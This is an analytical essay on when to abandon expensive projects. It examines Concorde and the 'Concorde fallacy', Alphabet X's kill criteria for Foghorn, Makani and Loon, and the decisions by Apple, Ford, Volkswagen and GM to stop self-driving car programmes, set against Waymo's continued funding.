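The economist David Henderson, who had worked in the Treasury and the Ministry of Aviation, published a cost-benefit analysis in 1977. He called Concorde and the Advanced Gas-cooled Reactor, a British nuclear power station design, "two of the three worst civil investment decisions in the history of mankind". He put their combined loss at £4.4 billion in 1975 prices, or about £33 billion in 2023 prices. He blamed government engineers who dominated advice to ministers, and a civil service culture that kept information inside departments and left nobody personally responsible for advice.

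Kelsey's archives largely support Henderson on the engineers and the flow of information. But Kelsey adds that ministers were not simply misled, since Rippon kept his officials' doubts from the Cabinet in 1970. He also rejects Henderson's claim that the government learned nothing, pointing out that in the 1970s it cut back both programmes and stopped trying to outdo the United States in such technology.

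Henderson's total measures the cost of the whole mistake, most of which ministers could no longer avoid by 1974. By then Britain had spent about £880 million on development and production, at March 1974 prices (Hansard, 1974). Stopping would have saved only £125–165 million, the difference between the first two choices in Benn's figures. Britain had spent no more than £25 million by 1964, so withdrawing then would have been much better, provided France agreed.

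Concorde's defenders point out that the engineers succeeded. By 1998 the aircraft had carried more than two million passengers, and the flights made an operating profit at premium fares. That profit was possible only because the governments had let the airlines write off what the aircraft cost, so it shows only that the aircraft were worth flying once they existed, not that they were worth building.

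Another defence of the programme is that it preserved skills. R. R. Duddy, an engineer and senior official on the project, argued in 1970 that cancellation would reduce the Bristol factory at Filton to a subcontractor for American firms. Other officials replied that employers had quickly taken on skilled workers after earlier aircraft cancellations. A 1971 study of Concorde's suppliers found that most of them did fairly straightforward work, which involved little new technology they could use in other products.

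British and French engineers also learned to work together on the programme. Perrier said they had never done so before and came to trust each other greatly. But the British government withdrew in 1969 from Airbus, the European project that became a great commercial success, and rejoined only ten years later. Michell attributed the withdrawal to the commitment to Concorde. John McEnery, another former official, blamed a choice to fund a Rolls-Royce engine instead, and pointed out that the British firm Hawker Siddeley stayed in Airbus with German money.

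### The American supersonic airliner

The United States was developing its own supersonic airliner, the Boeing 2707, which was to be larger and faster than Concorde. Congress ended its funding in 1971, before a prototype had flown. The United States had no foreign partner to compensate, so Congress could stop the programme by refusing to pay for more work. Kelsey suggests that a country which had just landed people on the Moon could also give up a prestige project more easily. Britain saw Concorde as one of its few leads over the Americans. A single comparison cannot show which difference mattered more.

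The cancellation removed Concorde's main rival, but Owen writes that it made Concorde's prospects even more doubtful, perhaps because airlines had reserved supersonic aircraft mainly for fear that their competitors would have them. No foreign airline went on to buy Concorde, so Congress does not appear to have given up a profitable market.

### How Concorde gave its name to a fallacy

The term "Concorde fallacy" began in biology. In 1972 the biologist Robert Trivers argued that the parent who had invested less in its young would be more tempted to desert them. Richard Dawkins and Tamsin Carlisle objected in *Nature* in 1976 that a parent should compare only the future costs and benefits of staying. Dawkins named the mistake after the airliner, whose supporters were said to defend it because of the money already spent on it.

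Biologists then looked for the fallacy in animals. In 1980 Dawkins and Jane Brockmann studied digger wasps that fought over a burrow both had stocked with prey. The winner would get all the prey, but how long each wasp fought depended on how much it had brought itself. This may be the best strategy for a wasp that cannot judge the total, even though it looks like the fallacy. Similarly, in Baliga and Ely's theory, people use past spending as a clue to reasons they have forgotten.

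Psychologists and economists already had their own term, the sunk-cost effect, and Arkes and Blumer's question about a nearly finished aircraft obviously resembles the Concorde case. In 1999 Hal Arkes and Peter Ayton treated the sunk-cost effect and the Concorde fallacy as the same error, and argued that nobody had found a clear case of it in animals.

Concorde only partly deserves its association with the sunk cost fallacy. The two governments started a programme with poor commercial prospects, and Britain probably should have left by 1970 at the latest, when its own officials doubted the main reasons for staying. But the surviving papers contain little sunk-cost reasoning. In the 1960s ministers had a better argument for continuing, because they had signed a treaty with no way out.

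## Alphabet's X and stopping conditions set in advance

The Concorde treaty contained no condition under which either government could leave. X, the research laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet, tells its teams to write down such conditions before they start. Google founded X in 2010 to work on moonshots that could become large businesses. Its Foghorn project made fuel from seawater and ended after two years. Two others, Makani and Loon, ran much longer and built machines that flew, but neither became a lasting business.

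### How X says it decides

Astro Teller, who runs X, thinks of each project as an option on the future that costs more and more to hold. He wants ideas that can become profitable within five to ten years, according to *Mental Models to Help You Cut Your Losses*, Behavioral Scientist's extract from Annie Duke's 2022 book *Quit*. If an idea would take less time, somebody else is probably already working on it, and if it would take more, the technology may be out of date when it arrives. Teller told Duke that X would buy a thousand options over a couple of years and needed only four a decade to reach Alphabet's chief executive.

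At that rate X has to find the bad ideas cheaply, so Teller tells teams to attack the hardest part first. His example is an act in which a monkey juggles flaming torches on a pedestal. Anyone can build a pedestal, so a team should find out whether it can train the monkey before spending anything on the pedestal. In an interview with Deloitte, Duke adds that a finished pedestal makes quitting harder because the team can point to the effort it has put in. Roberts and Weitzman's model also supports this order.

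Some projects can't follow that order. X once looked into the hyperloop, an experimental high-speed transport system. Laying track would have been easy, but X did not know whether passengers could board safely or whether the vehicles could get up to speed and brake. It could not have tested either on a couple of hundred yards of track and would have had to build nearly the whole system, so it quickly dropped the idea.

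Duke describes a good kill criterion as "a state and a date". She also accepts a spending limit in place of the date, so that a project must reach a result before spending a certain amount. This is better than a spending limit alone because it depends on a result, although a project that misses the result may still be worth its remaining cost. When she played poker, Duke also quit after losing a fixed amount. A loss at poker is some evidence of bad play, and she thought even elite players judged their own play poorly while they were losing.

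X also pays people to end failing projects. When Foghorn ended, everyone on the team received a bonus, according to The New York Times' *They Promised Us Jet Packs. They Promised the Bosses Profit* (2016). Teller said people will not admit a project is failing unless they can earn a bonus or a promotion for ending it. X's staff meetings begin with a "premortem", in which people predict how a technology might fall short. Teams also have to reach milestones before they can hire.

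The bonuses may matter more than the written criteria, since Boulding, Morgan and Staelin found that asking executives to set their own stopping rule had little effect. A manager whose job depends on a failing project has a rational reason to continue it, and a bonus removes that reason. But a bonus could also encourage a team to give up a good project, because the team collects the money at once and may never learn that stopping was a mistake.

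### Foghorn and the five-dollar gallon

In the summer of 2013, a member of X read a paper by Matthew Eisaman on turning seawater into liquid fuel. The process extracts carbon dioxide from the sea and combines it with hydrogen. Burning the fuel releases only the carbon taken from the sea, so it adds no new carbon dioxide to the atmosphere if the energy used to make it is clean.

In *Three things I learned from turning seawater into fuel*, Hannun (2016) explains how the team she led set its kill criterion. Fuel could sell for about $8 a gallon in the most expensive markets, such as Scandinavia. The team allowed $3 of that for distribution, marketing and profit, which left $5 for production. The team would stop if it could not see production costs falling to $5 within five years.

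The chemistry worked early. In 2014 a prototype made methanol from seawater, according to *Foghorn*, a project history written in the team's voice. Minerals from the seawater built up on its membranes, but the team found a way to protect the membranes. Hannun says half of the team's work went into estimating costs. A chemical engineer who had modelled oil refineries made sure the estimates included maintenance, labour, taxes and overheads.

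| Estimate or target | Cost per gallon of petrol equivalent |
|---|---|
| Early theoretical models | $5–10 |
| Kill criterion, to reach within five years | $5 |
| Forecast in August 2015, before the team had found cheap hydrogen | $8–16 |
| Forecast for the next few years when the project ended | About $15 |

All of these are calculations, because the team built only laboratory prototypes. The main obstacle was hydrogen. The most promising way to make it, which uses electricity to split steam, needed more than five years of development and a lot of capital. X ended Foghorn in January 2016. The project's leader told The New York Times that she thought the team could reach $5, but only in 15 to 20 years.

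X therefore applied its criterion about three years before the date it had set, based on a forecast. Waiting would have meant paying for three more years of work that the team expected to fail. But stopping on a forecast takes judgement, and Hannun found it harder than she had expected to know when a flaw was "fatal". The team kept asking whether a breakthrough was close. Nobody could rule that out, but the team could use a cost model to judge whether $5 in five years was likely.

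The accounts differ on the target. In *Foghorn*, the team initially aimed for a cost of $8 and outlined a path to $5 within five years. A cost of $15 exceeds both, so the decision would have been the same with either target. In August 2015, however, the forecast still began at $8, and a determined supporter of the project could have used that number to ask for another year.

Foghorn failed commercially because of a technical problem: nobody could make clean hydrogen cheaply enough. The five-year limit also mattered, and it reflected X's business more than the fuel's prospects. At a yearly discount rate of 10%, a payoff 17 years away is worth about a third as much as the same payoff five years away, compared with about 70% as much at a rate of 3%. A government with a longer horizon could therefore be right to fund this research even if a company was right to stop it.

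The team published its carbon capture work in *Indirect ocean capture of atmospheric CO2* (Eisaman, Rivest and colleagues, 2018). The paper estimated that, for a plant built beside a desalination works, keeping a tonne of carbon dioxide out of the atmosphere would probably cost $604, or $373 at best. Burning a gallon of petrol releases about 8.9 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so at those prices the carbon for a gallon of fuel would cost roughly $3.30 to $5.40, before paying for any hydrogen. The comparison is only approximate, because avoiding a tonne of emissions is different from delivering a tonne to a fuel plant, but it suggests that the team was far from reaching $5 a gallon.

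Others kept looking for cheaper methods. The Los Angeles Times' *The quest to make gasoline out of thin air* (2019) describes a start-up, Prometheus, whose carbon nanotube membranes made separating the carbon much cheaper and impressed Eisaman. X could have missed such an advance by stopping in 2016, though the fuel would need more than cheaper separation to be competitive.

### Makani's energy kites

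A group of kitesurfers founded Makani in 2006 to generate electricity from kites, and it spent its last seven years at Alphabet. Its final machine, the M600, looked like a glider with eight rotors. The rotors lifted it off the ground on a tether. It then flew in large circles while the wind turned the rotors, generating electricity that the tether carried down. Its main attraction was its low weight. Anderson's *Airborne Wind Energy Company Closes Shop, Opens Patents* gives 70 tons per megawatt for Makani's floating system, compared with 800 tons or more for a conventional floating turbine.

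Makani designed the M600 to produce 600 kilowatts, but its output fell far short, as Echeverri, Fricke and colleagues (2020), in *The Energy Kite*, openly admit. They give several reasons:

- The designers had been too optimistic about the lift and drag of a new, untested wing shape.
- The finished kite weighed 1,731 kilograms, while the original design allowed 919 for the full system.
- Rotors that generate power slow the air flowing over the tail. The designers had not allowed for this, so the rudder and elevator were too small.
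- The kite could not turn tightly enough to fly the small loops that produce the most power.

The team had flown the M600 only in winds of 5 to 12 metres per second, while offshore turbines can run in winds of up to 25. It began designing a successor with a wing about 60% larger, which it believed would reach 600 kilowatts. According to one chapter of the report, however, gusts and control errors would take 100 to 200 kilowatts off the successor's rated power. Alphabet ended funding in February 2020, before the design was complete.

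Makani's closing statements mention no cost or output that the kite had to reach by a set date. The M600's 600 kilowatts was a design goal, and when the kite missed it, the team started a new design. In *A Long and Windy Road*, Makani's chief executive, Felker (2020), said only that the road to commercialisation was "longer and riskier than hoped". The kite underperformed, and even a better one might not have made electricity as cheaply as ordinary turbines, which were becoming cheaper and more reliable every year.

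Makani did not clearly follow Teller's rule either. In his foreword to *The Energy Kite*, Felker writes that the company took on new challenges without waiting to solve earlier ones, because the world urgently needed clean power. A commercial kite would have to fly for months without maintenance, which no flying machine had ever done, and Makani had still not solved that problem after 13 years. The M600 was still falling short of its design output on land when the team flew it from a floating platform off Norway in August 2019. The team lost the kite on its final approach.

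Building the full-sized M600 before solving every technical question was defensible, because Makani may have had to build at that scale to discover the kite's problems. An earlier, much smaller kite had roughly matched its predicted output in moderate winds, so it gave little warning of them.

Alphabet gave away most of what could be salvaged from Makani. In *Sharing Makani with the World*, Echeverri (2020) announced the release of a three-part report, computer code, flight logs and technical videos, and a promise not to enforce Makani's patents. Giving these away does little to raise the owner's payoff from stopping, but it can help another company avoid the same mistakes. It also lets outsiders check why the kite underperformed, which they could not do from a short closing statement.

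### Loon and the optical links that became Taara

Loon tried to bring the internet to people in places too remote or too poor for ordinary networks. Its balloons floated in the stratosphere and passed signals to one another and to people below. In the nine years after work began in 2011, the team learned to steer the balloons and link them into a network. One flight lasted more than 300 days, according to Via Satellite's *Alphabet Shutters Loon Venture* (2021). Loon restored connections after natural disasters in Puerto Rico and Peru, and ran a pilot service in Kenya.

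Alphabet closed Loon in January 2021. Loon's chief executive, Alastair Westgarth, said the company had not found a way to get costs low enough for a sustainable business. *Loon's Final Flight* (Teller, 2021) described the road to commercial viability as "much longer and riskier than hoped". Felker had used almost the same words about Makani eleven months earlier. Neither Teller nor Westgarth mentioned a cost target that Loon had failed to meet by an agreed date.

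The balloons worked, so the failure was commercial. But Teller also wrote that Loon had always been a test of whether balloons could bring affordable internet to those "least able to pay". By his own rule, cost was the monkey, the hard problem to tackle first. The engineering was part of that problem, since a balloon that stays up for ten months costs far less per day than one that lasts a week, and the team could not know the cost of the service until it knew how long the balloons would last. A limit on the cost per user, to be met by a set date, would have tested the engineering and the economics together, as Foghorn's $5 a gallon did for its chemistry and economics.

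Duke gives X's general limit of five to ten years as an example of a stopping condition that combines a state with a date. The limit would not have stopped Makani or Loon sooner, because Makani spent seven years at Alphabet and Loon spent nine.

Loon's most useful result was its optical communication system, which used beams of light to carry more than 20 gigabits per second between balloons. X turned it into a separate project, Taara, which by January 2021 was working with partners in sub-Saharan Africa to provide fast internet, starting in Kenya. Taara already existed when Alphabet closed Loon, and Alphabet would keep the technology whether or not Loon continued, so its value was no reason to continue or to stop, though it can count as a benefit of having tried. X also published the Loon Collection, a catalogue of technical and other records from the project. Alphabet pledged $10 million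 to support internet access, entrepreneurship and education in Kenya, which counts as a cost of closing Loon.

### Weighing X's method

Most of what is public about X's decisions comes from X itself or from people it chose to talk to. In 2016 The New York Times reported that X had abandoned dozens of projects, some after years of work, and kept its budget secret. Of the three projects here, only Foghorn has a published kill criterion with a number and a date. Hannun and the newspaper both described it after the project had ended, so outsiders cannot check what the team wrote down at the start. Foghorn has also become a standard example, and X (2021) directs readers to a Harvard Business School case study about it. X has little reason to choose an example in which the team quietly changed its target.

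X was still publicising its failures in 2025. *Worth a Shot* (Forkin, 2025) describes Blixt, an attempt to build a simple, cheap fusion reactor. The team ended the project after deciding that its approach would not work, which makes Blixt a clearer technical failure than Foghorn or Loon. Such accounts are useful to other researchers, but they cannot show how often X stops projects at the right time.

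Teller told Duke that X does not always quit at the right moment but still earns "outsized returns" because it tries so hard to do so. X has not published figures to support this. In 2016 The New York Times described Google Brain as arguably X's biggest success. Brain, an artificial intelligence project, moved into Google in 2012 and improved its voice search and photo software. It never became the new business that X was set up to create, so a strict requirement to make its own profit might have ended it.

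Stopping quickly can also be expensive when the possible payoff is very large. Teller gives the example of a stalled team of 20 that will grow to 30 over the next year. If each person costs $400,000 a year, the year costs about $10 million. With success worth $10 billion, the extra year would pay for itself if it raised the chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point.

The best answer is that those people could be working on something else. X has many other ideas, most of which also promise huge payoffs, so the earlier model of a team that can search for new projects supports Teller's approach.

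Money from the parent company can weaken any of these rules. Alphabet lost $4.8 billion on its moonshot ventures in the year before it dropped Makani, according to Input, and could afford to continue. An enthusiastic founder can also protect a project from a rule that would stop it. Felker called Google co-founder Sergey Brin's support "instrumental" in Makani's progress. But Alphabet's money also paid for X's self-driving car project, which became Waymo, so tolerating long projects is not necessarily a mistake.

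X limits that tolerance mainly by turning projects into separate companies that have to justify themselves to investors. Some stay within Alphabet, as Loon did, and others leave it, as did the home-heating company Dandelion, which Hannun ran after Foghorn. Makani left X in 2019 to become an independent business inside Alphabet, with support from the energy company Shell. Alphabet withdrew the following year, and Makani could not find enough investment to continue.

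Outside investors have no earlier decision to defend, but they may stop too early, as in Bergemann and Hege's model. When Shell declined to develop Makani's kite technology in September 2020, it cited "the current economic environment", a reason that could also have led it to reject a much better kite.

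## Self-driving cars at Apple, Argo AI, Cruise and Waymo

Alphabet closed Makani and Loon but kept paying for its self-driving car project, which began at Google in 2009 and is now the company Waymo. Three other well-funded programmes with much the same goal stopped. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint company, Argo AI, in October 2022. Apple cancelled its car in February 2024, and General Motors (GM) stopped funding robotaxis (driverless taxis) at its subsidiary Cruise that December. Waymo now carries passengers in more than a dozen American cities, but that does not by itself show that the other three gave up too soon.

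### A car that needs no driver

The target was a car that needs no human driver. Engineers measure progress towards it on a scale from SAE International, a standards body, that runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5. The upper levels matter most here:

| Level | What the car does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watch the road all the time |
| 3 | Drives itself in some conditions | Take over when the car asks |
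| 4 | Drives itself in certain areas or conditions and copes with its own failures | Nothing, within those limits |
| 5 | Drives itself wherever a person could | Nothing |

Carmakers also use the unofficial term "Level 2+", usually for systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel while they watch the road. They often call Level 3 "eyes-off" driving.

In 2016 several companies expected to reach Level 4 within about five years. Ford said that August that it would have a car with no steering wheel or pedals in a ride-hailing service by 2021. A month later John Zimmer, a co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years. Both were wrong. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had also been too optimistic when he suggested in 2012 that ordinary people would have the technology within five years. Waymo did not open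 a driverless service to the general public until 2020, in Phoenix. A missed deadline therefore did not indicate whether a programme would eventually work.

Waymo, Argo and Cruise wanted fleets of Level 4 vehicles in cities they had mapped. A fleet operator can keep its cars off difficult roads, inspect them at a depot and spread the cost of their sensors over thousands of rides. Apple instead wanted a car to sell, and at one point imagined one that could drive itself on any terrain, according to *Apple's EV could be facing yet another delay* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). That is close to Level 5, which neither Apple nor Waymo has reached.

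| Programme | Period | Reported cost | What happened to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argo AI | 2017–2022 | $2.7 billion charge at Ford alone | Ford moved to Levels 2+ and 3 |
| Apple's car | 2014–2024 | More than $10 billion, by press accounts | Cut to Level 2+, then cancelled |
| Cruise | 2016–2024 under GM | More than $10 billion | GM moved to Level 3 |
| Waymo | 2009 to the present | No published total | Still Level 4 |

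### Apple's changing target

Apple never announced its car, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from people who spoke to journalists anonymously. *Apple pulls the plug on trying to create its own electric car* (Gurman, 2024), the Bloomberg report that broke the news of the cancellation, relied on such people, and Apple declined to comment. Many other accounts repeat Bloomberg's, so their agreement adds little evidence.

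By these accounts, Apple began its car project around 2014 and wanted to build a fully autonomous electric car with a limousine-like interior. The project had at least four leaders in ten years. Steve Zadesky ran it at first, Bob Mansfield took over in 2016, and Doug Field followed in 2018. When Field left for Ford in 2021, Kevin Lynch and Apple's chief operating officer, Jeff Williams, took charge. Under Mansfield, Apple reportedly stopped designing a whole car and concentrated on self-driving software. Tim Cook, the chief executive, said publicly in 2017 that the company was working on autonomous systems. Apple later went back to designing a whole car.

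In January 2024 Bloomberg's sources said that Apple had delayed its car's release by two years, to 2028, and cut the planned automation from Level 4 to Level 2+. About a month later Williams and Lynch told nearly 2,000 employees that the project was over.

Changing a project's target can delay it even when each new target is sensible. A car with no driver can have seats that face each other and needs no steering wheel, while a driver-assistance car needs a conventional cockpit and a way to check that the driver is paying attention. Moving from one to the other wastes part of the earlier work. If each design takes five years and the target changes every three, the team will never finish.

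But the difficulty of full autonomy may have caused the changes. Gurman writes that the project struggled nearly from the start, and a team that cannot make full autonomy work has good reason to try something easier. Leaders may also have left because the work was going badly. Outsiders cannot tell without Apple's internal records how much of the delay came from changes of plan and how much from the technical difficulty.

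The last change, from Level 4 to Level 2+, weakened the case for the car the most. A Level 4 car might have offered something no other carmaker could sell. The Level 2+ car would have arrived in 2028, priced at about $100,000, with features much like those Tesla already had. Executives doubted that it would earn Apple's usual profit margins. Meyer (2024) argues in *Apple's canned car put it in the unusual position* that it would probably not have been first in any important respect. The market had also become less attractive. Ford was losing around $1 billion a quarter on electric vehicles, and the Chinese company BYD was selling one at home for just over $11,000. The new target was easier to reach, but it was worth much less and would still take four more years of spending.

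Apple's board may have wanted either a product or an end to the spending, which would reconcile two reports that seem to conflict. In January, Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that the board had reportedly pushed Apple to develop the car faster. In February, Gurman wrote that the board worried about spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year on something that might never appear.

The press figure of more than $10 billion averages about $1 billion a year, more than the "hundreds of millions" that reportedly worried the board. Spending may have been higher in earlier years, or one of the figures may be wrong. Apple could afford either amount. It had spent $113 billion on research and development over the previous five years, or about $23 billion a year, so $1 billion would have been less than 5% of its annual spending.

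Skilled people were probably scarcer than money. Apple planned to move many of the car project's staff to generative AI, where investors thought the company was behind its competitors. This opportunity cost counts in favour of stopping, but only for staff who could do AI work, and the team included several hundred hardware engineers and car designers. Investors seemed relieved, though Apple's shares were up only about 0.5% that afternoon, which is too small a change to be much evidence about the decision. One investor, Gene Munster, wanted Apple to pursue both the car and AI.

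### Argo AI and Ford's doubts about profit

Argo began in 2017 with a $1 billion investment, according to CUNY (2022), a business-news site at the City University of New York's journalism school. Ford and Volkswagen eventually held about 39% each. People who spoke to Fortune (2022) said Ford's decision to leave led Volkswagen to leave too. Because one partner's exit was enough to bring Argo down, the two withdrawals are not two independent judgements of its technology. Under the Concorde treaty, by contrast, neither partner could easily leave without the other's consent.

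Ford took a $2.7 billion accounting charge to reduce the value of its stake in Argo AI and wrote off a cash investment of about $500 million, the Associated Press (2022) reported. The $2.7 billion charge only recorded value that Ford had already lost, so it was not a cost of stopping. It was still the main reason Ford reported a net loss for the quarter. Managers have an incentive to delay stopping a project because such losses often become public only when they give up.

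Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, told investors that companies had put an estimated $100 billion or more into Level 4 and that nobody had a profitable business model at scale. He was using past spending as evidence about the future, which is sound, because if so many well-funded teams had failed to find a way to make money, Ford was unlikely to find one soon. According to MarketBeat's *Ford Motor Q3 2022 Earnings Call Transcript*, Ford still believed that Level 4 would have a big effect on its business but expected "a very long road".

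Ford could also spend the money on Level 2+ and Level 3 systems, which were already bringing in revenue, and it planned to hire engineers from Argo to improve its own. Farley said of Level 4 that "we won't necessarily have to create that technology ourselves", according to Just Auto. Field, who had moved to Ford from Apple's car project, said that building a robotaxi for a dense city was "harder than putting a man on the moon". Buying Level 4 technology later might cost Ford less than developing it, provided that somebody else succeeded and was willing to sell.

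Ford and Apple both lowered their goals from Level 4 self-driving to driver assistance, but the easier goal was worth more to Ford. Ford could add the technology to cars it already made and sold in large numbers. Apple would have had to launch a car to sell the same feature.

### Cruise after the accident

GM bought Cruise in 2016 and spent more than $10 billion on it. By 2022 Cruise had reached Level 4 in part of San Francisco, where it was charging passengers for driverless rides. In October 2023 one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit (Nusca, 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*). California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles said the company had misrepresented safety information.

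GM kept funding Cruise for another 14 months. When it stopped, it cited growing competition among robotaxi companies and the time and money it would need to expand the service. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year. These reasons all concern the future, as the standard view requires. The accident probably strengthened them, because Cruise now had to win back regulators and passengers as well as improve its software.

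GM has since focused on cars that people own. It combined Cruise's engineers with its own and kept developing Super Cruise, a hands-free system it has sold since 2017 that requires drivers to watch the road. It plans an eyes-off version for 2028, according to *From ‘hands-free’ to ‘eyes-off’* (St. John and Householder, 2026). To prepare for it, GM has put hundreds of volunteers in a driving simulator and measured their eye movements and signs of stress. Sam Abuelsamid, a market researcher quoted in the article, expects customers to pay more for eyes-off driving because it gives them back some of their time. He also says that a group of companies is aiming for 2028, so GM may not have the market to itself.

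The system will appear first in the Cadillac Escalade IQ, a luxury electric SUV. GM will then extend it to its petrol-powered full-size SUVs and light pickups, and later to smaller crossovers, but has given no dates for these (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). Big pickups and SUVs are GM's best-selling and most profitable vehicles (Claims Journal, 2026, *GM Targets ‘Eyes-Off’ Autonomous Driving for Pickups, SUVs*). Like Ford, GM can earn money from an easier goal because it already has the customers.

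GM may also return to robotaxis. Its chief product officer, Sterling Anderson, said in June 2026 that its work on personal cars would eventually converge with robotaxis (Popa, 2026, *GM says its self-driving cars will eventually double as robotaxis*). If he is right, GM closed its robotaxi business but kept some option value.

Google's experience gives some reason to doubt that driver assistance leads naturally to full autonomy. Around 2013 its team tested a highway assistance system on employees, who were supposed to watch the road but stopped paying attention. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters in 2017 that the company had dropped the system for this reason and worked only on cars that needed no driver. An eyes-off system avoids part of the problem because drivers may look away, but they still have to take over when alerted.

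### Waymo in late 2026

Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). It operates in 15 American cities and gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). In February 2026 it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas. The number of cities has since more than doubled, but weekly rides have grown by only about a quarter, so the newer cities have added few rides so far. Waymo opened its service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa only on October 14, according to *From the road* (Waymo, 2026).

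California still accounts for most of Waymo's rides. State data in Hubbard (2026), *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, show about 357,000 rides a week there in September, up 50% in a year. That would be about 70% of a weekly total of half a million. The data also show that Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their California miles without a passenger from July to September, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand or that Waymo was moving cars to prepare for new areas.

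Waymo says that over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer causing serious injury or worse. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautioned that Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so data from older miles may be a poor guide to the safety of the present system. The Californian data are consistent with Waymo's figures. Reported collisions, including the most minor contact, fell from 291 to 201 between the second and third quarters, although the cars drove 18% more miles.

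Freeways are a serious exception. On November 5 three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, another tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. On November 11 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said nobody was hurt, but it paused driverless freeway rides across the country, as it had after similar incidents in May. Waymo had offered these rides in only five of its operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Its cars can still use city streets, and Level 4 allows limits on where a car can drive, so Waymo has still reached the target in a narrower area.

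Waymo also still needs people to help its cars. Its remote staff did so 161,824 times in California in the third quarter, or about four times for every 100 rides. Reimer prefers to call the cars "highly automated". No human drives them from the front seat, but Waymo has to pay for the remote help, and the need for it has been rising with the miles driven, including those without passengers.

Alphabet does not publish Waymo's profit or loss separately. Its Other Bets division, which contains Waymo and several smaller businesses, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, up from a loss of $1.43 billion a year earlier. The 2026 loss would equal about $300 a ride if Waymo caused all of it and provided half a million rides a week. Waymo's actual loss per ride must be different, and much of the spending presumably pays for expansion and further research. The division's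 revenue grew by only 8% in the year, far more slowly than Waymo's rides, and Alphabet does not explain why in its accounts.

Investors nevertheless expect large profits. In February 2026 Waymo raised $16 billion from Alphabet and outside investors at a valuation of $126 billion, and in October it borrowed $5 billion from lenders including PIMCO and Blackstone. Support from new investors and lenders is some evidence that Alphabet is not simply escalating its commitment, though they could be wrong about the profits.

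### What each company knew when it stopped

Waymo's progress shows that Level 4 was reachable in some cities. Argo and Cruise might still never have reached the same scale, and even if they had, they might not have earned back the cost. We can infer even less about Apple's original plan, because a private car that drives itself anywhere is much harder to build than a taxi that works in mapped cities.

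When Ford gave up on Argo in October 2022, it could see that Level 4 worked, because Waymo was running a public service in Phoenix and Cruise was charging for rides in San Francisco. Ford doubted that the technology would be profitable. Four years later, the Alphabet division that includes Waymo still loses more than $5 for every dollar of revenue, so Ford's doubt has held up so far. Stopping could still have been a mistake, because a large enough eventual profit can justify many years of losses. But Ford had another use for its engineers and some prospect of buying the technology later, so its decision is easy to defend given what it knew at the time.

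By February 2024 Apple had decided that it could not sell a Level 4 car by 2028. The remaining proposal was to sell an expensive electric car with ordinary driver assistance in a difficult market, and Apple had never made a car. Stopping looks right on that evidence. The earlier decision to continue is more doubtful. If Apple's engineers had known for years that full autonomy was out of reach for this kind of car, the company stopped too late, but their forecasts are not public.

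GM's decision is the hardest to judge. Cruise had already carried paying passengers without a driver, so GM gave up a working system, though one with a damaged reputation. Judging by Waymo's own figures, Waymo had given only about five million rides in total by the end of 2024, and averaged fewer than 100,000 a week that year. The press reported that Waymo was valued at about $45 billion that October.

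A rough calculation shows how much GM's decision on Cruise depended on Waymo's future value. Suppose that Cruise needed another $10 billion and, as a successful runner-up, would be worth a third as much as Waymo. At a Waymo valuation of $45 billion, a successful Cruise would be worth $15 billion, so GM needed at least a 67% chance of success to justify continuing. At Waymo's 2026 valuation of $126 billion, a successful Cruise would be worth $42 billion, and a 24% chance would be enough. If GM thought the chance was 50%, it should have stopped at the $45 billion valuation but continued at the $126 billion one. GM could not have known the 2026 valuation in 2024, but it could have allowed for the possibility that Waymo's value would rise and the possibility that its growth would stall.

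If Alphabet had closed Waymo after ten years, as Apple did with its car project, it would have done so in 2019, the year before Waymo opened its driverless service to the public. A limit of five or six years, roughly Argo's lifetime, would have ended Waymo in 2014 or 2015. This is a good argument against stopping a programme because of its age alone, but it does not show that Argo needed only another five years. Later programmes also started with better sensors and software than Google had in 2009, so the same number of years without success should have worried their owners more.

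Alphabet could also wait more easily than a carmaker. In the third quarter of 2026, the loss at Other Bets equalled about 5% of Alphabet's total operating income of $40.6 billion. Alphabet could afford the project, but whether it was worth the money depends on profits Waymo has yet to earn.

### How a rival's lead affects the decision

A competitor's success shows that the target is reachable, which would settle the main uncertainty in the breakthrough model. But it also reduces the reward for a programme that is behind, because the leader can win customers, gain experience and earn regulators' trust first.

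Suppose a company needs to spend another $10 billion on its driverless car. Nobody has yet succeeded, and the company thinks it has a 30% chance of being first, which would be worth $50 billion. The expected payoff is $15 billion, so it should continue. Then a rival launches a working service. The company raises its own chance of success to 80%, but now expects second place to be worth only $10 billion. The expected payoff falls to $8 billion, so the company should stop, even though its chance of technical success has more than doubled.

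The answer changes if the market has room for several companies. If second place is worth $20 billion, the expected payoff is $16 billion and the company should continue. It would break even if second place were worth $12.5 billion. Robotaxis may leave room for a second company, because a lead in Phoenix does not automatically bring customers in Boston. But a company that already has working software can take it to a new city before a rival has finished developing its own.

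A rival's lead can also make it cheaper to catch up, because a follower can copy methods that work, hire experienced engineers or buy the technology, as Farley suggested Ford might. It can therefore make sense to pause a programme and return later. But the leader may refuse to sell, or may charge so much that the follower would have done better to develop its own system.

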